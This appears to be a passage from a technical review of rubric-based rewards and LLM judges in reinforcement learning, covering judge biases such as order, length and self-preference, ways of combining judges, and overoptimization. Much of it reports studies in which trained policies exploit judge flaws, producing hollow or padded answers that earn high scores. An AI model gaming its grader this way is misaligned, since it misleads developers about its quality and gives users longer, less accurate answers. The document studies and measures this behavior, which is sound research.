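Developers validate a reward hoping that better agreement before training will lead to a better policy after it. Wen and colleagues tested this in simulation. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each pair, they compared a policy optimized for the substitute with one optimized for the true reward.

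They did this in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the unchanged policy writes n answers and the reward picks one. The substitute's accuracy on held-out pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policy's success. The second was training the policy by proximal policy optimization, and the correlation was 0.61. Accuracy helped predict success in both cases, but reward models with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

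*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap with real benchmarks. Its test asks a reward model to find the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models and seven benchmarks, scores on the test correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a policy that started at an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with test accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, averaging roughly 60.

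The trained policy was much worse when the reward model had started from a different base model or been trained on different prompts than the policy, even if the reward model was among the top scorers. It isn't clear that this applies to judges with rubrics, since Gunjal and colleagues successfully trained a Qwen policy with a judge from OpenAI.

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this pattern. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but most training algorithms also respond to their size. If a reward gives nearly the same number to all the answers the policy is likely to write, each training step barely changes the policy. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of these rewards raised to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer.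 Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it needs only the order of the rewards to pick the top answer.

To test the theory, researchers treated one strong reward model as the truth and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several substitutes for it. One substitute kept the true order of all answers but shrank the differences between their rewards.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
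|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from stored answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small differences improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the substitute rewards improved the policy more than the true reward did. After one pass, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's true improvement, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the negative one is largely due to the accurate reward whose differences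 were deliberately made small. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, because policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, so developers can't all rely on a single ranking to choose a judge.

GRPO partly corrects for low reward variance by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This restores differences that the reward has shrunk, but it magnifies the judge's random errors by the same factor. It can't separate tied answers, and with a rubric, low variance usually takes the form of ties. A developer can check for ties in advance by grading some groups of the policy's answers and counting how many groups contain at least two different rewards.

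For rubrics, the evidence comes from comparisons within individual studies and is mixed. Higher accuracy on stored preference pairs coincided with better policies in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, but not always in those by Shen and colleagues or in the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues.

A low correlation within prompts is a good reason to reject a rubric, because a reward that can't rank the policy's answers is unlikely to train it well. Among rubrics that pass, a difference of a few points is only a weak reason to prefer one. To choose among the finalists, the developer can do a short training run with each and have people compare the resulting policies blind. This takes more computation, but it directly measures which rubric produces the better policy.

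## How reliable a judge's verdicts are

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still produce very different policies, because training also depends on which answers the mistakes fall on. Random errors are unrelated to anything the policy can change about its answers, so they largely cancel over thousands of answers. A bias depends on some feature of the answers, such as length, and pushes every update in the same direction. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that grading errors only add noise when a judge evaluates a fixed set of answers, but that any systematic error becomes an incentive in training.

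Suppose a verdict of "met" on C2, the criterion about warning signs, earns a reward of 1. The judge passes 10% of the answers that lack the signs (its false positive rate) and fails 5% of the answers that list them (its false negative rate). Of 1,000 answers, 500 list the signs and 500 don't, and half of each group are long.

If the errors are equally common in long and short answers, the judge passes 475 of the 500 answers with the signs and 50 of the 500 without them. The average rewards are 0.95 and 0.10, so the errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.85, but answers with the signs still earn more on average. Long and short answers both pass 52.5% of the time. In a small sample, one length may pass more often by chance. The standard error of the difference in pass rates is about 7 percentage points with 100 answers of each length and 0.7 points with 10,000 of each.

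Now suppose that the same 75 errors all fall on long answers. The error rates for long answers double to 20% and 10%, and the judge grades every short answer correctly. Its accuracy is still 92.5%, but length now affects the reward, by an amount that depends on how often the policy lists the signs:

| Answers that list the signs | Long answers passed | Short answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 10% |
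| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% | 90% |

A policy that seldom lists the signs gains 17 points, on average, by writing longer answers, whatever the added text contains. Grading more answers only makes this difference more certain. Once more than two-thirds of the answers list the signs, the false negatives outweigh the false positives and the bias favors shorter answers. A developer who checks only the overall error rates would see no difference between the two judges, so the developer needs to break the errors down by length and by any other feature that the policy could easily change.

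### Repeated readings and order effects

The simplest way to find random error is to have the judge rate the same answer again. Averaging K independent ratings divides the variance of the random error by K, so the first few extra ratings help most. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges rate stories and news summaries up to ten times, with the rating options in a different order each time. For the judges whose agreement with people improved, three ratings gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten, and five gave about 85%. This is similar to the pattern expected from independent noise, where three ratings would remove 74% of the variance that ten would remove, and five would remove 89%.

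A judge's rating can depend on the order in which the options are listed, and repeating the same prompt doesn't remove this bias because it recurs in every reading. Ten readings of an identical prompt did worse than ten readings with the options in different orders in 8 of 12 comparisons, and were never clearly better. If each rating appears equally often in each of five positions, a judge that ignores position picks each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, so no single order suits every judge. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. Shortening the scale didn't solve the problem, because for most judges the bias was larger with two or nine options than with three or five.

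Changing only the order of the options changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Xu and colleagues also found that when one call covers several criteria, the order of the criteria changes the ratings. Randomizing the order for each reading worked about as well as using a carefully balanced set of orders, and it is easy to add to any setup that already takes several readings.

Order matters even more when a judge compares two answers directly. In their benchmark of long outputs, Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts and counted how often the judge picked the same position both times. On creative writing, Kimi K2.6 did so for 10.6% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini for 78.7%. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time. Rubric-ARM runs each comparison in both orders for this reason.

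### Length

Judges give longer answers higher scores, but longer answers are often better. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), scores from nine judges rose with length, but the link effectively disappeared once the researchers controlled for human scores of the same answers. On those answers, the judges' scores rose with length about as much as human scores did.

That result doesn't rule out mistakes on particular long answers. One user in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered software syntax and other general topics, but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. Across the benchmark, the accuracy of four strong judges fell as outputs grew longer on three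 of six datasets, including one of research reports, but not on creative writing or medical reviews. On material like those three datasets, judges make more errors on long answers, as in the second version of the worked case.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own writing or that of related models. This is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly for the good reason that they are better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two explanations with a regression, which in simplified form is

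judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it).

The baseline accounts for general leniency, and β measures how closely the judge follows people's ratings. With those accounted for, γ measures the judge's preference for its own answers, and λ measures its preference for answers from models in its family. Suppose the baseline is 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the one written by another model and 0.65 to its own. Without the human scores, a judge that writes weak answers could look fair, because its bias would offset the low scores its answers deserve.

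The nine models each answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers, and three trained annotators scored every answer on up to six qualities. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. These biases were small, but so were the differences between models. The gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the bias.

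The method depends on the human scores, and the annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low (an average alpha of 0.28). If those scores miss part of an answer's real quality, the regression can count that part as bias. But the main results changed little when scores from unrelated models replaced the human scores.

A language-model judge can favour its own answers even when the criteria are narrow yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, so that the correct verdicts were known. They divided each judge's false positive rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. On programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5.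 GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its mistakes were disproportionately in its own favour. A strong model's failures may be harder to spot, which could raise the ratio, but GPT-5's was still between 7 and 15 among answers of similar difficulty.

A program can't check HealthBench verdicts, so the standard was the majority vote of five judges from different model families. After an adjustment for general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own responses more than 4 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points too high. The Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own responses. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe faults, such as C5. It was also stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy.

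In GRPO, a constant bonus for the policy's writing would have no effect, because every answer in a group would receive it. The bias matters if some of the policy's answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others do, because training then rewards the resemblance. Pombal and colleagues expect this to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train any policies to test it.

### What separate criteria fix

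Judging each answer separately avoids the order effect between two answers. It also avoids direct comparison, where Pombal and colleagues found by far the most self-preference. They found no less self-preference when the judge gave separate verdicts on each criterion than when it gave one number, the fraction of criteria met. Grading one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than grading them all together, but it prevents the order of the criteria from affecting the verdicts.

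Splitting a judgment into separate criteria does not remove a judge's general leniency or its preference for certain positions in a list of options. The judge also remains sensitive to wording, since it still has to interpret each criterion. In the ResearchRubrics experiment, restating the same criteria at greater length lowered the judge's agreement with human graders.

### One set of rubrics, five judges

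These faults would matter less if all reasonable judges led to the same policy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Judging the Judges* by changing only the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, with GRPO on the medical and scientific rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight answers to each of eight prompts per step, or 6,400 answers per run.

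GPT-4o-mini graded the medical policies on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench. The researchers measured answer lengths separately, on 1,000 prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench | Mean length (characters) | Answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.257 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
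| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 3,869 | 42.9% |

The best judge improved the policy about twice as much as the worst. Answers grew much longer under every judge for which length was measured, and nearly tripled in length under GPT-OSS-120B. That policy scored only 0.208 on the 1,000 prompts, where the token limit cut off nearly all its answers, compared with 0.322 on the full set with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

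Some of the extra text was unnecessary. When the researchers added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer fell to 1,815 characters and the score on the 1,000 prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The short length limit favoured the penalised policy because it cut off many of the unpenalised policy's answers, but the policy could still earn much the same score with half the text.

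### Combining judges

A majority vote of three judges with independent errors would cut a false positive rate of 10% to 2.8% and a false negative rate of 5% to 0.7%, but it can't remove a bias that all three share. Pombal and colleagues found that voting among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference and gave equal or better accuracy, but some of the bias remained.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, averaging two judges' ratings worked less well than using the better judge alone. Training on the mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 for Gemini alone and 0.338 for DeepSeek alone. The researchers therefore developed two other ways to use a second judge.

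One gives more weight to the more confident judge. It uses the expected rating E from the study by Huynh and colleagues, here on a scale of 1 to 5, and measures how widely the judge's probabilities p(k) for each rating k spread around E:

variance = sum of (k − E)² × p(k)

confidence c = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5 × (c₁ + c₂)).

The probabilities given earlier for answer C, the one with the false claim about food, have an expected rating of 2.78 and a variance of 0.71, so the confidence is 0.58. Suppose a second judge puts 90% of its probability on a rating of 2 and 10% on a rating of 1. Its expected rating is 1.9 and its confidence is 0.92. The combined rating is 2.24, which is a little closer to the second judge's rating than the plain average of 2.34 is. The reward is 2.24 / 5 = 0.45.

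The other method drops answers on which the judges disagree strongly. It computes

disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 4

and compares the result with a threshold, which was 0.30 for medicine. Above the threshold, the answer's reward becomes the mean reward of the group's remaining answers. Its advantage is then zero, and it has no influence on the update. For answer C, the disagreement is (2.78 − 1.9) / 4 = 0.22, so C stays. If the second judge were surer that the food claim is false and gave C an expected rating of 1.2, the disagreement would be 0.40 and C would drop out. The update would then do nothing to discourage the falsehood, even though one judge had caught it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for safety problems that only one judge notices.

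| Judges and method | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

The best combination beat the best single judge by 2.5 points. Its judge fees were $4.46 per run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o, a more expensive single judge whose policy scored 0.335.

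Because GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the examiner, GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the answers. The best combination still came first, with 35.5 out of 100 against 33.2 for DeepSeek alone. The scores of the policies trained by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fell by 5.1 and 3.1 points, while the DeepSeek policy's score fell by 0.7. That is what one would expect if the GPT-trained policies had learned habits that GPT judges in particular reward.

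The reported intervals may understate how much these results depend on chance. The HealthBench intervals, about one point either way, account for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. In one series of runs, the score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Dropping so few answers is unlikely to have lowered the score by four points at 2% and raised it at 5%, so separate runs probably differ by several points, which is as much as the spread between the five judges. On GPQA Diamond, though, the researchers trained five policies for each setup. The best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a significant difference.

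Most of the disagreement in the logs was also systematic. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model as judges, the rule dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those cases. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a no, but the answer said that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek 1.96. A uniform difference in strictness would cancel out, but leniency towards answers that break the rubric is a bias, which comparing the two judges revealed here. Using DeepSeek only as a filter, with GPT-4o-mini still supplying the rewards, raised the score from 33.9 to just 34.2.

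### Fixed wording and quoted evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system meant to reduce changes in how a judge interprets a rubric. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist with rules about evidence, and the system uses this version unchanged for every text. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites supporting passages, which a program checks against the text. Finally, a regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the marks into a score on the scale the human scorers used.

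Hong and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large misses more heavily. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Method | School essays | Summaries | Learners' English essays | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score from the raw rubric | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| The same, adjusted to human scores | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
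| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| RULERS without fixed wording | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |

Removing either the fixed wording or the evidence lowered agreement on all four datasets, by 2 to 7 points. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the consistent drop is more convincing than any single difference. On the two sets of essays, most of the lead over the adjusted single score remained after removing either one. The regression probably explains some of that lead, because it can learn from human scores how much each quality should count, whereas with the single score it has only one number to adjust.

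RULERS was also generally more stable than methods that gave the judge the raw rubric when the researchers reversed the order of the criteria or reworded them without changing their meaning. With short, simple rubrics, all the methods were fairly stable.

For a training reward, the checklist and the evidence look more useful than the adjustment to human scores, because a training set with a different rubric for every prompt won't have 200 human-scored answers for each one. For the evidence, a program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the answer, but not that the passage is true or supports the verdict.

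### Code and reference answers

A program can do part of the judge's work when a criterion has a definite answer. Yu and colleagues at Huawei apply this to questions about images. Their judge extracts a value, such as a time or a position, from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct value, which the judge never sees. The judge still grades criteria that need interpretation.

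The system was tested on 1,000 bad answers written for the purpose, including some that never state a conclusion and some designed to fool the judge. Without the program, the judge gave undeserved credit on 15.1% of the criteria for answers with no conclusion and 21.2% for those designed to fool it. With the program, the rates were 11.5% and 18.0%. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% either way, so a test on ordinary answers alone would not have shown the benefit. Letting the judge see the correct values raised the two rates to 15.7% and 22.4%, probably because it sometimes copied a value that the answer didn't contain.

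For other tasks, a reference answer gives the judge knowledge it may lack. On the long-output benchmark's tasks that had reference answers, Chen and colleagues' eight judges averaged 52.6% accuracy without them and 58.7% with them. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from one dataset, in which the judge had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 54.9% to 81.7%, while the average gain elsewhere was about 2 points. For the ibuprofen question, a reference answer that includes the fact that food doesn't remove the bleeding risk would help with C5. It would do little for C4, which is about plain language and has no correct answer to look up.

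### Dropping criteria that judges can't grade consistently

Developers can also remove the criteria that cause the most trouble. *From Structure to Validity* includes agreement between two judges on six sample answers among its tests for new criteria. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use at least three judges and give each criterion the score

(1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + answers graded).

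The added constants keep a few lucky agreements from producing a perfect score. A criterion with agreement on 9 of 10 answers scores 10/12, or 0.83, and passes the strictest threshold of 0.80, while one with agreement on 7 scores 0.67 and fails. Requiring agreement on every answer would be too harsh, because if each of three judges independently made a mistake 4.5% of the time, only about a quarter of sound criteria would pass a test on ten answers.

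On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The higher figure covers only the criteria the filter kept, so the judges didn't get better at grading the others. On one set of financial reports, the same threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria. In the ibuprofen rubric, the filter would probably remove C5 first, the criterion that matters most to the readers.

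The filter also relies on agreement among judges, but Han and Kim found that judges that agree with one another don't necessarily agree with people. On the legal tasks, a criterion's score had a correlation of only 0.13 with how well the judges matched the human labels. The judges marked criteria as met in 55.6% to 62.9% of cases, while people did so in 47.1%. When judges pass the same undeserving answers, they agree with one another, so the filter can't detect their shared leniency.

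## What happens when a model is trained against the rubric

Training rewards the policy for giving answers that the judge scores too leniently. Critics of rubric rewards think this undermines the idea of validating a judge beforehand. The developer tests the judge on ordinary answers, but training then leads the policy to produce mostly what the judge overrates, including kinds of answer too rare to appear in the test.

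Suppose the policy gives three kinds of answer to the ibuprofen question. Sound answers deserve a reward of 0.8 and thin ones 0.4, and the judge scores both correctly. One answer in a hundred is hollow, meaning it mentions every topic in the rubric but tells the user nothing definite. A hollow answer deserves 0.2, but the judge gives it 1. The formula from *Chasing the Tail* gives the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β, and a smaller β lets training change the policy more.

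| | Sound | Thin | Hollow | Average reward | Average deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.1 | 69% | 5% | 26% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.05 | 27% | under 0.1% | 73% | 0.95 | 0.36 |

This judge was right about 99 answers in 100, and a validation set of 100 answers would have had a 37% chance of containing no hollow ones. Moderate training improves the policy, but harder training makes it worse than it was at the start, even as the reward reaches its highest value.

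The critics conclude that developers should reward only what a program can check, as DeepSeek did for mathematics and code. Under this rule, developers would have to give up reinforcement learning for questions like the one about ibuprofen. Whether that is necessary depends on how quickly policies find a judge's flaws in practice and whether developers can notice in time.

### Learned reward models as a precedent

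Reward models trained on human preferences show the same rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and used the large one to measure the true gain.

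The gain depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. With d as the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much the probabilities of answers have changed, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: true gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (a − b × log d).

Here a describes how fast the policy improves at first, and b describes how strongly the small model's errors reduce that improvement. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

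Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A penalty for drift acted like stopping early, leaving the policy at a different point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy rewards would raise the true reward by less than the proxy indicated, but would never lower it.

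Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Moving the policy further than about log M therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. But a judge with a rubric hasn't learned its standard from M comparisons, so a developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop training on a rubric.

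### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference and graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, the two judges compared with the panel's majority as follows:

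| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Undeserved credit, medicine | Undeserved credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

(Undeserved credit is the share of all verdicts in which the judge said "met" and the panel said "not met".)

To follow what happened during training, the researchers defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. Then

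exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

If the judge newly credited C1, C2 and C4 in the ibuprofen rubric and the whole panel rejected C2, the rate would be 3 / (5 + 3 + 1), or 33%. If even one panel member accepted C2, the rate would be 0, so the definition is conservative.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

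Some of this may be noise. If an answer fails a criterion at both checkpoints but the judge changes its verdict to a pass by chance, the change counts as a new credit that the panel rejects. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few genuine new credits, so these chance credits make up a larger share. The rate could therefore rise even if the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. The scores are better evidence of harm. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, that policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

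*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the reference judge had only been stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout training but would still have risen along with GPT-4o-mini's.

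### How judges award undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples here are for C2, "names at least two warning signs of bleeding".

| Mistake | Share | Example |
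|---|---|---|
| Full credit for part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer names only black stools |
| Credit for something implied | 34.6% | The answer says to "watch for problems" |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | The answer lists signs of an allergic reaction |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the share of each type of mistake was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The most common type, at 32.9%, was ignoring one of two requirements that a criterion combined. This is another reason to split such criteria, though the researchers didn't test the effect of doing so.

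### A stopping signal from the policy

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then computed how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

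gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it.

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. Training should close the gap as long as the policy is learning what the rubric asks for.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. Stopping there had only a small benefit. Across the three sizes of medical policy, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on panel reward, while the one chosen by the training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points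 below it.

The same experiment suggests that the policies failed to learn a large part of the rubric. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric, but the policy trained under the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The gap also measures only progress towards the rubric, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the rubric is wrong.

### A correctly applied rubric can still mislead

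The second finding of Mahmoud and colleagues concerns exactly that problem. They compared the medical policy trained by the strong judge with the model before training, using the same three frontier models in two ways. When the models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated individual qualities from 1 to 7:

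| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

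Longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also made more incorrect statements, but the proportion of statements that were incorrect hardly changed. Even so, one false sentence about ibuprofen can harm a user. *Eat Your Precision* predicts this imbalance, though the evidence here is a correlation. Nobody retrained the policy on a rubric with more weight on faults to see whether that would reduce the damage.

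A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and by 0.31 under the strong one. The policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

How far to trust these results depends on the model judges, because no people compared the two sets of answers. The judges that saw no rubric still had instructions that listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Judges with a different general instruction might have preferred the untrained model less often.

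Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria against those of medical and scientific experts, using answers from older models. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored just over 80 in both fields, which is within the panel's range, so when the panel unanimously rejects a credit that judge gave, it isn't clear that the panel is right. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, is stronger because it also agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Each setup was trained only once, so it's unknown how much luck affected the results.

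### Which flaw the policy finds first

Every judge has some flaws, and a developer can't repair them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether one can tell before training which flaw a policy will exploit first. Their answer is a simple product:

exposure = how often the starting policy writes such an answer × how often the judge accepts it.

GRPO can reinforce a kind of answer only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it. Suppose the judge accepts one kind of worthless answer 90% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, but the policy writes the first kind only 0.5% of the time and the second 4% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the judge rewards the first kind about 1.2 times per step and the second about 3.1 times. The policy should therefore exploit the second kind sooner, although the judge is three times as likely to accept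 the first.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. The judges compared answers with a reference solution, which is simpler than grading with a rubric. The policy exploited flaws in the judge in 12 runs, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first flaw in 6 runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in 2. Flaws with higher exposure were also exploited earlier, which suggests that the policy starts exploiting a flaw after a roughly fixed number of rewards.

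All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when most of the answers in its group fail, and a fake answer that was accepted earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. For rubrics, this suggests checking most closely the prompts where the policy seldom scores well.

Repairing one flaw gave little protection. In two runs, a rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and the policy moved to another flaw with a delay of 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure describes only the starting policy. In several runs, the policy later switched from the first flaw to one that the judge accepted more readily.

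In 174,760 attempts, the original policy wrote only 19 answers that exploited the rubric, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of 14 known kinds of exploitation. Control runs without those examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study therefore shows which of several known flaws a policy exploits first, but a larger policy working on open-ended questions may exploit one that nobody has thought to measure.

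### Planted biases

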